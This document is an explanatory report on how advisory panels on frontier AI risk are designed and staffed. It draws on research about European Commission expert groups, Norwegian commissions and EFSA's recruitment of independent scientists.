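# Government advisory panels on frontier AI risk: how they are set up and who sits on them

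## What an advisory panel on frontier AI is and how one is built

An advisory panel is a group of outside experts that gives a government or an international body advice it need not follow. Governments have long relied on such panels for advice on food, chemicals, medicines and the climate, and the European Union and the United Nations now each have one for artificial intelligence. Much of the recent interest concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The worries include misuse of these models in cyberattacks, unintended behaviour, and theft of the models. The companies that train them, called frontier developers, include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

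A government that wants a panel has to decide how to structure it and whom to appoint, and each decision affects the other. A scientist may decline a seat if the panel's task is vague and its future is uncertain, or if the seat involves heavy procedure and years of meetings. It is therefore hard to predict whether a formal charter, a permanent mandate and a division into subgroups will attract scientists or deter them. Choosing members is also awkward because the people who know most about frontier models often work for the companies whose products the panel has to judge.

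### Panels, regulators, evaluators and forums

An advisory panel can only persuade the officials it reports to, and they may ignore it, whereas a regulator can order a company to do something and punish it for refusing. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has said that it remains fully independent in how it assesses the views it gathers from experts. It wrote this in a reply on the website of the European Ombudsman, the EU's complaints body, when it had about 660 expert groups and some 460 subgroups.

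A model evaluator tests a model by giving it tasks and recording the results. An auditor also examines the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) defines such auditing as outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, along with an assessment of its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditors it describes would interview staff and examine training processes and governance records. An advisory panel usually reads what evaluators, auditors and academics have found, rather than investigating directly, and explains to the government what the findings mean.

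In a stakeholder forum, members speak for the groups that a policy affects. A trade association's delegate is supposed to argue for the association's interests there, but not on a scientific panel. Advisory bodies often mix the two types. Marchsteiner's *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* describes the usual purpose of American federal committees as exchanging policy ideas among experts and affected parties to produce recommendations.

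Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, assign these jobs to different kinds of international institution. Their "Commission on Frontier AI" would build scientific consensus on opportunities and risks. A different organisation would set standards and perhaps monitor compliance. They want a buffer between the experts and the policymakers who act on their states' interests, because they expect states to try to politicise the science. Several of them worked for or with Google DeepMind or OpenAI when they wrote the paper, which suggests that even expertise on governing AI is partly found in the companies that build it.

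### The design choices

A panel's charter is the legal act or written mandate that sets its task, membership, term and procedures. In the United States, the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 covers many committees that the President or an agency sets up or uses, if at least one member is from outside the federal workforce. The General Services Administration (GSA) tells agencies to state in the charter the categories of member, the official who appoints them, and whether they serve at that official's discretion.

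The European Commission's *Horizontal rules on the creation and operation of Commission expert groups* (2016) distinguish formal from informal groups. The Commission sets up a formal group by adopting a decision, which is a legal act. A single department can set up an informal group without a legal act if the responsible Commissioner and Vice-President and the Secretariat-General, the Commission's central coordinating office, agree. Informal groups still have a defined mandate and an entry in a public register, and the department must usually advertise for members. In what follows, bodies that EU legislation creates directly also count as formal, although the Commission lists them separately.

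Officials choose between the two forms partly by how much political impact they expect the group's work to have, which complicates any comparison. If formal groups turn out to have more scientists, the legal form may have attracted them, or the formal groups may have had more important subjects.

A standing panel has a continuing mandate, while a temporary panel ends when its task or fixed period is over. Members' terms are set separately from the panel's duration. The Commission's rules allow each to be fixed or unlimited, so a standing panel can replace its whole membership every few years.

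A subgroup is a working group or subcommittee that prepares part of a panel's work. It may include people who are not full members, so a specialist can contribute on one subject without taking on the rest. For American committees, GSA says a subcommittee must report to its parent committee and may not give advice directly to the agency, which leaves the parent committee in control of the result.

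Members differ in whom they speak for. The government appoints some experts in a personal capacity, for their own knowledge, and they may not take instructions from an employer or government. Representative members speak for a company, association, government or other organisation. American law has a similar division, described in the guide *Advisory Committee Members*. A "special government employee" works for the government for at most 130 days in any 365, exercises their own best judgment and must deliberate free from conflicts of interest. A representative presents the point of view of an outside body.

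The Commission's rules are more finely divided, with five types of member:

| Type | Who sits | Speaks for |
|---|---|---|
| A | An individual in a personal capacity | Nobody else; must act independently and in the public interest |
| B | An individual | A common interest that several stakeholder organisations share |
| C | An organisation, such as a company, NGO, trade union or university | The organisation |
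| D | A national, regional or local authority of a member state | The authority |
| E | Another public body, such as an EU agency or a non-EU government | The body |

Universities appear under type C, so a professor may attend either as an independent expert or as a university's delegate. A count of scientists that includes only type A members will miss the delegates.

Different bodies may nominate and appoint a panel's members. Organisations and public authorities on a Commission group choose their own representatives, though the Commission may refuse a type C nominee if it gives reasons. For members who sit as individuals, the decision that creates a formal group must state whether the Commission, a Director General or another official appoints them. American law is less prescriptive. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, the Act does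 not specify how agencies must appoint members, although an agency that sets up a committee at its own discretion must file a plan for balancing the membership.

Some panel members receive a fee and others are unpaid. In the United States, even a special government employee may work without compensation, and many do.

Access to confidential information is harder to arrange. The European Commission's *Call for Applications for the Selection of Members* (2020) bound members, invited experts and observers to professional secrecy and to the EU's rules for classified information. This duty lets a company share documents with less fear of a leak, but does not oblige it to share any. American committees must also meet in public unless one of a few statutory exceptions applies, so they need an exception to discuss a company's unpublished test results.

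A conflict of interest is a financial or professional tie that could bias, or appear to bias, a member's advice. A government can exclude a person who has a conflict, or it can rely on recusal, in which the member withdraws from a particular discussion or vote because of the conflict. It can also impose a cooling-off period, which is the time a person must wait after leaving a company before advising on matters that affect it.

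### From search to acceptance

Before a scientist appears on a panel's membership list, the government has to seek scientists, and the scientist has to apply or be invited and then accept. Any of these steps can fail on its own.

The search covers where officials look for members and whom they prefer. A department that wants industry delegates will write its criteria to suit them, and few scientists will qualify. Under the Commission's rules, the department normally publishes a call with its selection criteria and leaves it open for at least four weeks. It may also keep a call open permanently, or skip the public call in urgent cases.

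Recruiting by application depends on scientists hearing of the call and thinking the form worth filling in. For a seat held in a personal capacity at the Commission, the application includes a declaration of interests and a CV. Inviting scientists spares them most of that effort, but officials can invite only people they already know or can find.

Once scientists have a definite offer, they weigh the workload, pay, secrecy, the panel's likely influence and whether their employer will allow them to join. Some will have considered these things before deciding whether to apply, so a low number of refusals does not prove that the terms are attractive.

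A membership list shows only the result of all three steps. Suppose two governments each end up with five university scientists on a panel of twenty. The first advertised, received a hundred applications from scientists, and made five offers, all of which were accepted. The second invited forty scientists, and thirty-five declined. To add more scientists, the first government could appoint more of its applicants, whereas the second would have to find out why people refuse.

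The Commission's procedures also make membership counts for its expert groups harder to interpret. Departments may keep a reserve of suitable candidates to replace members who leave, and these people were willing to serve but are not listed as members. If an applicant for an independent seat has a conflict of interest, they may instead join as a type B representative after the department consults the stakeholders concerned.

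### Why frontier AI makes recruitment hard

Many of the people a panel would want have left universities. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, linked publication records to US Census employment data for 42,000 AI researchers. By 2019, 68% of them worked in industry, up from 48% in 2001. "Industry" here means every employer outside universities and colleges, including government laboratories, and the data end before the current AI boom.

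The education chapter of the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual compilation by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, has more recent data on new graduates. In 2024, 65% of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada went into industry, down from 77% in 2022. The number going to companies rose only from 280 to 288, while the number staying in academia rose from 79 to 145. The institute sees this as a challenge to the idea of a brain drain. That seems fair for the newest cohort, but a few hundred graduates a year will not quickly change where senior people work.

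The split between universities and companies depends heavily on what one counts:

| What is counted | Place and year | Universities | Companies | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers with publications | US, 2019 | 32% | 68% (all non-university employers) | Akcigit and colleagues |
| New AI PhDs entering academia, government or industry | US and Canada, 2024 | 33% | 65% | Stanford HAI |
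| AI publications in computer science | World, 2024 | 68.1% | 11.5% | Stanford HAI |
| Notable AI models | World, 2025 | 1 of 95 | 87 of 95 | Stanford HAI |

Universities still write most of the papers, but companies build almost all the models. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba alone account for 42 of the 95 models in the last row, which comes from a hand-picked list by the research organisation Epoch AI, not a census. Akcigit and colleagues attribute part of the shift to the cost of data, specialised hardware and cloud computing, which few universities can afford. A panel that reviews the published literature can therefore find most of the expertise it needs in universities, but one that has to judge how a particular frontier model was trained will probably need somebody who has worked on such models.

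Officials who search for panel members by publication record will tend to overlook company scientists. Akcigit and colleagues found that researchers who moved permanently from academia to industry wrote 65% fewer papers a year and took out many more patents. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) reports that the share of empirical papers at five large AI conferences with at least one industry author has fallen since a peak between 2018 and 2021. Officials will also compete with companies for the scientists they do find. In *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, Miserocchi, Noray and Wu compared authors whose papers a leading AI conference accepted with similar authors whose papers it rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to a top technology firm within one to three years by 2 to 6 percentage points.

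Money makes independence hard to establish even when a scientist is willing. Earnings at the top 1% level in industry rose from $595,000 in 2001 to $1.94 million in 2021 (in 2015 dollars), against $392,000 for the academic equivalent. No panel fee will matter much to someone with industry earnings that high. Technology companies also commonly pay senior staff partly in shares, so a researcher who has left may still gain or lose with the company's value. Governments therefore need rules on shareholdings as well as on employers. A university post does not guarantee independence either. Akcigit and colleagues found that a growing share of AI academics' income comes from second jobs, and the true share is higher because their data miss most consulting.

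An outside panel may never learn facts about a model that its developer knows from the start. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, Stanford HAI reports, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of the training data or the length of training for several of their largest systems. Brundage and colleagues point out that outsiders can rarely tell from public information under what exact conditions a company ran a safety test, or whether it softened or withheld a bad result. Developers that let outside assessors in do so under individual contracts, and can substantially influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessors publish. A company employee on the panel might know the missing facts but would often not be free to disclose them.

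Models also change faster than committees normally report. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks, because developers adjust the model and the software around it, and users change what they do with it. The Commission's public calls last at least four weeks, so such a conclusion may become misleading before the panel has any members. Ho and colleagues suggest that the pace of change may call for "less institutionalized" scientific panels instead of a large intergovernmental commission, but they did not test this.

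There is a reasonable case for a standing panel. It has already recruited its members when a new model appears, whereas a government that starts from nothing each time faces the recruiting delay again. Some of the subject also changes slowly. Brundage and colleagues count a company's governance and safety culture among the things that reviewers can examine periodically, and a six-month wait for a report matters much less for those questions than for questions about a model released last week.

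## When scientists sit on European Commission expert groups and Norwegian commissions

In 2007 the European Commission had more than 1,200 expert groups, all listed in a public register. That is enough for researchers to compare who sat on formal and informal groups, and on standing and temporary ones. There are far too few AI panels for a similar comparison.

Expert groups give Commission departments outside advice on preparing policy or monitoring how it works in practice. Robert distinguishes them from the Council's working groups, where member states negotiate, and from the "comitology" committees, where national officials help the Commission carry out its executive functions. Expert groups answer only to the Commission's administration. They do much of their work early, while officials are still defining the problem.

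Gornitzka and Sverdrup (2010), in *Enlightened Decision Making. The Role of Scientists in EU Governance*, found scientists in about a third of European Commission expert groups, seldom as the only members. Christensen and Gornitzka (2022), in *Expertise in EU policy-making*, reported that national civil servants sat in over 80%. If both figures are right, at least two in five of the groups with a scientist also had a national official. Gornitzka and Sverdrup (2008), in *Who are the experts?*, concluded that the Commission drew its information disproportionately from national administrations, which helped it to anticipate reactions to its proposals.

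*Societal Inclusion in Expert Venues* (Gornitzka and Sverdrup, 2015) describes the database behind this work. It covers all 1,236 groups that the register listed as active in January 2007, but excludes the independent experts who evaluate research proposals and monitor research projects. It records each group's tasks, the types of member who took part, and whether the group was formal or informal and permanent or temporary. Critics have accused the Commission of seating corporate representatives as experts in a "personal capacity". The database cannot detect this because it relies on the register's own categories.

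The "third" is a share of groups, so a group with one professor among thirty officials counts the same as a group of thirty professors. Scientists may have held a much smaller share of the seats.

### Informal and temporary groups

Gornitzka and Sverdrup found in 2010 that scientists were more likely to sit in informal groups than in formal ones, and in temporary groups than in permanent ones. Scientists were also more likely to be involved in the early stages of policy-making and less likely in mature policy fields. The abstract gives only the direction of these differences, not their size.

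This suggests that a formal charter and a permanent mandate may not help a government attract scientists. Scientists may well prefer shorter commitments and less procedure, but nobody in this research asked them whether they had turned down a seat, or why.

The finding about mature fields is more encouraging for AI, which is a young subject for the EU. The Commission's scientific panel on AI has a formal charter but works in a new policy field, so one of the 2010 results suggests that it would find recruiting scientists harder than usual, and the other suggests easier. The net effect can't be predicted without the sizes of the two effects.

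### Business, trade unions and NGOs

The 2015 paper covers "societal actors", its term for companies and business associations, trade unions and employers' organisations, NGOs, consumer organisations, and professional associations. At least one of these sat in 498 groups, or 40%. Gornitzka and Sverdrup thought that repeated consultation might become routine, in which case societal actors should appear more often in formal and permanent groups.

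They tested this with a regression on 1,127 groups, predicting whether a group included any societal actor. The regression controlled for the EU's legal powers in the policy area, the department's main task, the group's tasks, the age of the policy portfolio, and the number of interest groups active in the field. Other things equal, formal groups were 0.6 percentage points more likely than informal ones to include a societal actor, and permanent groups were 2.4 points more likely than temporary ones. Neither difference was statistically significant.

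Form could still have a modest effect, but a large overall effect is unlikely. The standard errors are 3.5 and 3.2 points, so the 95% confidence intervals run from about −6 to +7 points for formal groups and from about −4 to +9 for permanent ones. The whole model accounts for only about a tenth of the variation between groups.

The overall result also hides differences between types of member. Gornitzka and Sverdrup ran separate regressions for each type and reported the results for formal groups as odds ratios, where a value above 1 means that the type was more likely to be present in a formal group than in an informal one:

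| Type of member | Share of groups with this type | Odds ratio, formal against informal | Permanent against temporary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 29% | 1.30 (not significant) | Not significant |
| NGOs | 17% | 1.47 | Not significant |
| Professional associations | 13% | 0.59 | Not significant |
| Trade unions and employers' organisations | 12% | 3.27 | Not significant |
| Consumer organisations | 8% | 1.82 | 3.01 |

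An odds ratio of 3.27 means that the odds of unions and employers being present were 3.27 times as high in formal groups as in comparable informal ones, not that they were 3.27 times as likely to be present. If they sat in 10% of informal groups of some kind, the odds would be 1 to 9. Multiplying those odds by 3.27 gives 3.27 to 9, or a probability of about 27% for comparable formal groups, which is still a large difference.

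Professional associations were the only type significantly less common in formal groups, so their pattern is the closest to that of the scientists. They were also more common in groups that helped to prepare policy and less common in groups that monitored what member states were doing. Unions and employers were more common in monitoring groups and in groups set up for an exchange of views. A plausible reading is that departments used informal groups when they wanted specialist knowledge and formal groups when they wanted organisations to speak for their members.

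Like professional associations, companies and business associations appeared more often in groups preparing policy and less often in monitoring groups, but whether a group was formal made no significant difference to their presence. They also tended to sit in the same groups as other outsiders. The presence of business had a correlation of 0.22 with the presence of scientists and 0.40 with that of consumer organisations. Gornitzka and Sverdrup read this mixing as some evidence against the claim that companies had captured the groups. It is fairly weak evidence, because a company can dominate a discussion even with a consumer delegate in the room, and Gornitzka and Sverdrup acknowledge that their data do not measure influence inside a group. Christensen and Gornitzka cite work in which Chalmers argues that strong business interests have captured the groups.

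In *Biased access?*, Rasmussen and Gross (2014) linked data on membership of the Commission's advisory committees to data on registered EU interest groups, so they could compare the organisations that got seats with those that might have. Business interests dominated the committees but did not generally have an advantage in selection over other types of group. Supranational interest groups did have an advantage, especially on permanent committees. Lobbying budgets also mattered for access, though how much they mattered varied by type of group.

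Rasmussen and Gross studied interest groups, so their result for permanent committees cannot be assumed to hold for scientists. An interest group has a clear motive to seek a permanent seat, because it gives the group regular access to officials. A university chemist has less use for that access and may see the seat mainly as a series of meetings. The method is worth applying to scientists, but this would require a list of those qualified to advise on each subject, which the expert group database does not have.

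### Whether form or task drives the pattern

Formal standing groups may exist mainly to bring national officials together. Christensen and Gornitzka describe how the Commission uses expert groups to sound out member states, win their support for proposals and learn how EU policy works in each country. A chemist has little to add to a meeting about whether member states have written a directive into national law on time. But a department that has six months to answer a new scientific question has good reason to set up an informal temporary group and invite scientists. If so, scientists would be more common in informal temporary groups even if they had no preference about a group's form.

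The correlations in the 2015 paper fit this account. Groups with officials from national ministries were less likely to include business (−0.19) or consumer organisations (−0.21). Scientists tended to sit with business, NGOs and professional associations, and to a lesser extent with national officials. Christensen and Gornitzka see scientists as helping to shape proposals more than to monitor how governments carry them out. These correlations are all fairly weak, and one of 0.22 accounts for about 5% of the variation, but they suggest that the Commission ran groups with different members for different purposes.

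*Who Consults?* (Gornitzka and Sverdrup, 2007) found large differences in how Commission departments used expert groups and little coordination between them. It attributed the differences partly to deliberate design and policy tasks, but largely to other factors, including departments' legal and administrative capacities and the routines each had gradually developed. Metz, in *The European Commission, Expert Groups, and the Policy Process*, likewise found that the Commission used groups for several purposes and that their institutional frameworks varied substantially. A department that habitually works through informal groups may also have better contacts in universities. If so, comparing it with a department that prefers formal groups would make informality look attractive to scientists when the real cause was the department's contacts.

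The 2015 regression controls for four kinds of group task (preparing policy, drafting implementing measures, exchanging views, and monitoring), but this solves only part of the problem. Two groups that both "assist in preparation" may have very different jobs. One might estimate the safe level of a chemical while the other negotiates the wording of a politically sensitive bill, and officials would want different people for each. The register also has no measure of a group's expected political impact, which may have influenced the choice of form.

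Another difficulty is that Commission officials decide who sits in a group, and Gornitzka and Sverdrup note that they mostly do so within the departments and their units. A low number of scientists in formal groups may therefore mean that officials did not ask for any, or asked and failed to get them. Scientists may also have advised by another route. Christensen and Gornitzka list several: EU agencies do much of the technical work, networks of national experts (often academics) send regular reports, and the Commission orders outside studies. A formal group of national officials might rely heavily on science without having a scientist as a member.

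Comparing formal and informal groups with the same task in the same department would give better evidence on the effect of formal status, provided that the reasons some were formal had nothing to do with their subject. A rule change that forced some informal groups to become formal would also help, if someone counted invitations and refusals before and after. The published findings on the 2007 register include nothing close to either comparison.

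### A worked example of seeking and accepting

Invented numbers show why refusals matter. Suppose that 60% of informal groups look for a scientist, and that 70% of those find at least one who accepts. Then 42% of informal groups will have a scientist. Suppose also that only 28% of formal groups have one. Two quite different situations would produce that figure:

| | Groups that seek a scientist | Of those, groups that succeed | All groups with a scientist |
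|---|---|---|---|
| Informal groups | 60% | 70% | 42% |
| Formal groups, if officials seek fewer scientists | 40% | 70% | 28% |
| Formal groups, if fewer scientists accept | 60% | about 47% | 28% |

In the second row, scientists are as willing to join formal groups as informal ones, but fewer departments want them in formal groups, perhaps because those groups deal with coordination between ministries. Making the groups informal would not bring in more scientists unless it also changed what officials were looking for. In the third row, officials want scientists as often as before but have more trouble getting them, so the workload, pay or procedure may need to change.

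A record of failed searches can help show whether formal groups have fewer scientists because officials seek fewer or because scientists are less willing to join. The membership figures are the same in both cases. In the example, officials look for a scientist for 60 of every 100 informal groups and fail to find one for 18. For every 100 formal groups, the number of failed searches falls to 12 if officials seek fewer scientists and rises to 32 if scientists are less willing to join.

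Even a success rate can hide much reluctance, because officials may keep asking until somebody agrees. Suppose each scientist independently has a 30% chance of accepting. A department that invites four will get at least one about 76% of the time. If a more burdensome form of group halves the chance of acceptance to 15%, the department can invite eight and succeed about 73% of the time. The register would show almost no difference, but the officials would have invited twice as many scientists and might have ended up with their sixth or seventh choice.

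A government setting up an AI panel could easily collect this information by recording whom it approached, who declined and what reason they gave. It would also help to record who asked about the post but did not apply.

### Norway's temporary commissions

Norway allows a different kind of comparison because its government kept using the same type of body for decades while the membership changed. The Cabinet or a ministry appoints a temporary commission to investigate a policy problem and propose solutions. The ministry sets written terms of reference, and the commission usually works for a year or more. It reviews existing knowledge, sometimes carries out or orders new research, and delivers a public report, normally before the government has proposed a specific policy.

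Christensen and Hesstvedt (2018), in *Expertisation or greater representation?*, collected data on 1,530 reports that Norwegian commissions delivered between 1972 and 2016. They excluded commissions whose main job was to draft legal texts, which left 1,125 reports and 9,954 memberships. They classified members by the affiliation printed in the report, counting people in academic positions at universities and research institutes as academics.

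Academics rose from 7% of commission members in the 1970s to 26% in the latest decade. Their share grew in every five-year period except the last, and between 2007 and 2011 they were the largest single group, ahead of civil servants. The number of academics also grew, even though the number of reports fell from about 45 a year in the 1970s to about 12 a year in 2012–2016. Commissions also became larger, from an average of eight members per report in the 1970s to about eleven in 2010–2016. These figures imply that the average number of academics per report rose from about half in the 1970s to about three in recent years.

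As academics' share of members grew, civil servants' share fell more than that of interest groups. Civil servants made up between 40% and 50% of members in the first three decades but later only around 30%. The number of seats held by interest groups fell from 236 in the 1970s to 98 in the 2010s, but their share of all members stayed fairly stable until the late 1990s before slipping to 16%. Christensen and Hesstvedt suggest that ministries may have needed specialised knowledge that their own staff lacked, or may have wanted to make policies look better founded, but their data cannot separate the two motives.

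All the Norwegian commissions were temporary, so the data cannot show whether scientists prefer temporary panels to standing ones. Academics' share of seats nearly quadrupled without any change from temporary to standing bodies, and the most obvious possible cause is that ministries invited more academics. The commissions also complicate any claim that scientists avoid formality, because academics joined in growing numbers even though a ministry appoints the members, gives them written terms and publishes their report.

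Membership also varied widely between ministries that used the same kind of commission:

| Appointing ministry | Academics, 1972–2016 | Interest groups, 1972–2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Education | 18.2% | 7.9% |
| Justice | 17.1% | 9.5% |
| Finance | 16.9% | 18.8% |
| Labour | 9.6% | 42.3% |
| Defence | 4.8% | 7.8% |
| Transportation | 3.9% | 14.5% |

The Ministry of Labour gave more than two-fifths of its seats to interest groups, which is unsurprising when the subject is often wages or working conditions. Transport commissions consisted mostly of civil servants. These differences suggest that a panel's task, or the habits of the ministry behind it, strongly influences who sits on it. Over time, the academic share more than tripled in finance and education, but in health and social services it fell back below 20% in the most recent period.

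The figures are imperfect because a commission that produced several reports counts several times, and about 11% of the memberships lack a usable affiliation. For Education, which has the highest academic share of the six ministries in the table, 21% lack one. Academic participation may not have risen everywhere. Christensen and Hesstvedt cite a Danish study that found an increase, but Sweden increasingly appoints a single investigator, often a judge or civil servant. They warn against generalising beyond the Nordic countries, which have long relied on commissions of this kind.

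Comparison with the Commission's expert groups also needs care, because the Norwegian 26% is a share of members, while the European third is the share of groups that have at least one scientist. Adding professors to commissions that already had one would raise the share of members but not the share of commissions with a scientist.

### How the Commission used scientists' advice

Scientists' willingness to serve presumably depends on whether anyone will use their advice. In *How does the European Commission use scientific expertise?*, Rimkutė and Haverland (2014) surveyed scientists who sat on the Commission's expert groups. They took names from the public register, sent an online questionnaire to 423 people at academic institutions between April and June 2011, and received 120 replies (28%). Respondents resembled the full list in gender, academic status and location, although members who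 worked with the research department were somewhat under-represented.

The questionnaire had twelve statements about three ways in which officials might use science: to understand and solve a problem, to justify a policy they had already chosen, or to make their department look competent and powerful. Respondents marked their agreement on a seven-point scale.

Most believed their work had mattered. Nearly all (97%) said officials had used science to broaden their understanding of the issues, and 82% agreed that scientific knowledge had gone into the legislative proposal. Only 18% thought officials had used science to enhance their department's prestige rather than to write the proposal, and 62% disagreed.

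Some 44% of respondents had also noticed the department looking for scientific arguments to support its own position. A smaller share, 35%, agreed that the Commission already had a clear vision of the new policy and that the presence of scientists did not change it, while 54% disagreed. As many as 70% agreed that officials had used science to justify choices made in advance, but Rimkutė and Haverland consider that statement too general. In their statistical analysis, the answers to it grouped with the answers about problem-solving, so it probably did not measure what they intended. The answers to the more specific statements are better evidence, and they suggest that officials often had a preferred answer but could be persuaded to change it.

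The survey covers only people who joined. Scientists who expected officials to ignore them may have stayed away, and disappointed members may have been less likely to respond. Members can also easily overestimate their influence, and Rimkutė and Haverland did not compare the replies with the text of the proposals. They focused on the drafting stage, before the Council and the European Parliament apply pressure, and they accept that the Commission may use science more strategically later. Christensen and Gornitzka cite the survey alongside a less flattering study by Littoz-Monnet, who argues that officials use ethics committees for political ends under the guise of technical content.

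The survey still gives a government one reasonable argument to use when recruiting, which is that most scientists on past groups thought their advice reached the proposal. The argument is weaker for AI, because employment, fisheries and research accounted for more than 60% of the people surveyed, while the Commission's department for information society and media accounted for only 0.2%, or one person.

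### Changes since 2007

The system that Gornitzka and Sverdrup measured has shrunk. In 2015 they noted that the number of registered groups had dropped since 2007 and that some of the heaviest users had made large cuts, but that nobody had documented how this affected who took part. Robert puts the number of groups at about 800. By the time the Commission replied to the European Ombudsman's inquiry into the groups' transparency, there were about 660, little more than half the 2007 total. The average group may now be more open to scientists than in 2007 if departments mainly closed dormant standing groups, or less open if they stopped creating short-lived technical ones.

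The Commission adopted new horizontal rules for its expert groups in May 2016. A month earlier, Freund's *Who are the experts?* (2016), written for the campaign organisation Transparency International EU, had described the groups as a mix of industry lobbyists, NGOs, trade unions and other practitioners, far from the popular image of scientists in white coats. The Green group in the European Parliament objected in *European Commission reforms Expert Groups* (Greens/EFA, 2016) that transparency remained optional and that the Commission had not committed to a fair and balanced membership. The 2007 data predate these rules, so they cannot show whether public calls and declarations of interests have since brought in more scientists or put them off.

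Subgroups are a bigger gap in the evidence. They could give a formal standing panel some of the flexibility of a temporary one, but none of the studies discussed here estimates their effect on whether scientists take part. The 2015 regression has no variable for subgroups, the Norwegian data do not include them, and the survey of scientists had no question about them.

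## The European Food Safety Authority and the recruitment of independent scientists

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), a standing EU agency with a charter in EU law, assesses risks in food, animal feed and plant health. Every few years it has to find about 180 scientists for its panels. Unlike the Commission's register of expert groups, EFSA's reports show how many people applied and at what stage they dropped out. EFSA also relies heavily on subgroups, which it calls working groups.

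EFSA's panels only advise. The Commission, usually with national officials, decides what companies may sell, and occasionally departs from the advice. The European Commission's *REFIT Evaluation of the General Food Law* (2018) mentions a health claim about glucose and energy metabolism. EFSA's opinion was favourable, but the EU left the claim off its authorised list because the claim conflicted with accepted nutrition principles.

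### Panels, terms and pay

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 178/2002* (2002) established EFSA as part of an overhaul of EU food law that followed several food crises, including "mad cow disease". The reform separated the scientists who assess a risk from the officials who decide what to do about it. Each of EFSA's scientific panels covers one field, such as pesticides or genetically modified organisms. A Scientific Committee, consisting of the panel chairs and six other independent experts, keeps the panels' methods consistent and answers questions that involve more than one panel's field.

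Scientists apply to EFSA as individuals. The Executive Director selects candidates and the Management Board appoints them, whereas national governments appoint members at the EU's medicines and chemicals agencies. EFSA members served three-year terms until a 2019 reform extended them to five years. In 2017 EFSA proposed to its board a limit of three terms on the same panel.

Panel members keep their ordinary jobs. Of the 183 people whom EFSA proposed for seats in 2024, 40% worked at universities, 38% at government or public research institutes and 14% at national risk assessment bodies. An older recruitment notice, Agriculture XPRT's *EFSA calls for experts to join Scientific Panels*, offered expenses and a flat allowance for each meeting day, but no salary. *Recruitment Errors* (2017), by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, put the allowance at €385 a day.

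### Why scientists and their employers hold back

By 2018 the Commission was worried about EFSA's supply of scientists. The average age of its experts had risen from 53.6 in 2012 to 55.3 in 2015, and some of the panels that assess products for authorisation had trouble attracting new members. The European Commission gave several reasons:

- Panel work did too little for a scientist's career.
- The compensation was modest, both for experts and for their employers.
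- The work took a lot of time.
- The independence rules made no allowance for the growing number of research partnerships between public bodies and companies.

Only the last reason was quantified. In the most recent selection, EFSA had disqualified 34 candidates on independence grounds although they were above the quality threshold.

Employers matter because they give up part of a scientist's working time. Corporate Europe Observatory cited EFSA's director as saying that national food safety organisations were increasingly reluctant to send their experts. In *The 3rd Independent External Evaluation of EFSA 2011-2016*, Ludden, Godfrey and colleagues (2018) thought the most important long-term risk to EFSA's scientific work was its reliance on unpaid experts (presumably "unpaid" because the daily allowance is not a salary) and willing employers. They suggested offering the employers staff exchanges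 and training, and holding some working group meetings in member states rather than at EFSA's base in Parma, Italy.

Younger scientists have another reason not to join EFSA's panels. Much of EFSA's work uses company-owned data, which Corporate Europe Observatory pointed out that scientists cannot use in their own publications. A researcher who needs papers to get a permanent post may reasonably decide not to spend several years on a panel. Ludden and colleagues recommended that EFSA let experts publish longer articles on their assessments in high-impact journals.

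These explanations are plausible, but a survey of scientists who had turned EFSA down would be stronger evidence. Ludden and colleagues drew on 82 interviews and more than 1,600 survey responses, all from EFSA's stakeholders, including its own staff and panel members. Scientists who had never considered applying would be hard to reach this way. The reviews also cannot show which obstacle matters most. A government that raised the fee might gain very few members if the main problem was that universities gave no credit for the work.

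### The 2019 reform

The Commission first proposed a larger role for national governments. Under a recital of its 2018 proposal, quoted in Parltrack's *4 Amendments of Simona Bonafè*, member states would have nominated candidates for the panels and EFSA's director would have chosen among them. This might have made the scientists' employers more cooperative, since many are national bodies, but it would also have given governments control over who could be chosen.

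In the final law, *Regulation (EU) 2019/1381* (2019), the European Parliament and Council kept the open call and asked member states to help ensure a sufficient pool of candidates. EFSA now has member states publicise its calls. The lawmakers justified the change by citing a fall in the number of candidates, but EFSA had reported in 2018 that the number of applicants was in line with the previous renewal. Before 2018, EFSA renewed its panels in two batches, so whether the number fell may depend on which earlier calls are counted. There is better evidence for ageing panels and for shortages in particular fields than for a general fall in candidates.

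### Two selection rounds compared

EFSA's reports on its 2017 and 2023 calls give these figures:

| Stage | 2017 call | 2023 call |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,079 | 1,529 |
| Eligible | 984 | 1,264 |
| Suitable after scoring | 485 | 797 |
| Proposed for a seat | 174 | 183 |
| Proposed for the reserve list | 311 | 614 |
| Screened declarations of interests that passed | 90% | 93% |

EFSA shows that a formal standing body can attract plenty of applicants, even with a charter and long terms. It had more than eight for each seat in 2023, up from about six in 2017, although the term had increased from three years to five. This is consistent with the finding that scientists sat more often on the Commission's informal and temporary groups, because nobody knows how many would have applied to a less formal version of EFSA.

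Besides offering a longer term, EFSA ran a webinar for the 2023 call, produced videos with current members, gave national bodies publicity material and extended the deadline by two weeks to get enough applications. Any of these other measures could have brought in more applicants.

The share of eligible applicants who passed EFSA's evaluation rose from 49% in 2017 to 63% in 2023, but EFSA had made the evaluation easier, which could explain the rise by itself. In *EFSA Panel Renewal 2024-2029* (2024), Kriz, who headed EFSA's risk assessment services, described the rise in suitable candidates as an increase in both quality and quantity. In 2017, applicants first needed 40 points out of 100 for managing scientific projects and communicating science, and 254 eligible people failed. Those who passed then needed 60 out of 100 for their experience in scientific assessment, their publications and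 their reviewing. In 2023, EFSA dropped the first test and lowered the pass mark on the second to 50.

Newcomers were also much less likely to be chosen than the totals suggest. Existing panel members made up about 9% of applicants in 2023 but 51% of those proposed for seats. Roughly two in three existing members who applied were proposed, compared with about one in sixteen other applicants. Only 7 of the 183 people proposed were under 40, although 330 people under 40 had applied. Kriz still listed the attractiveness of the role and the inclusion of early and mid-career scientists among the lessons from the round.

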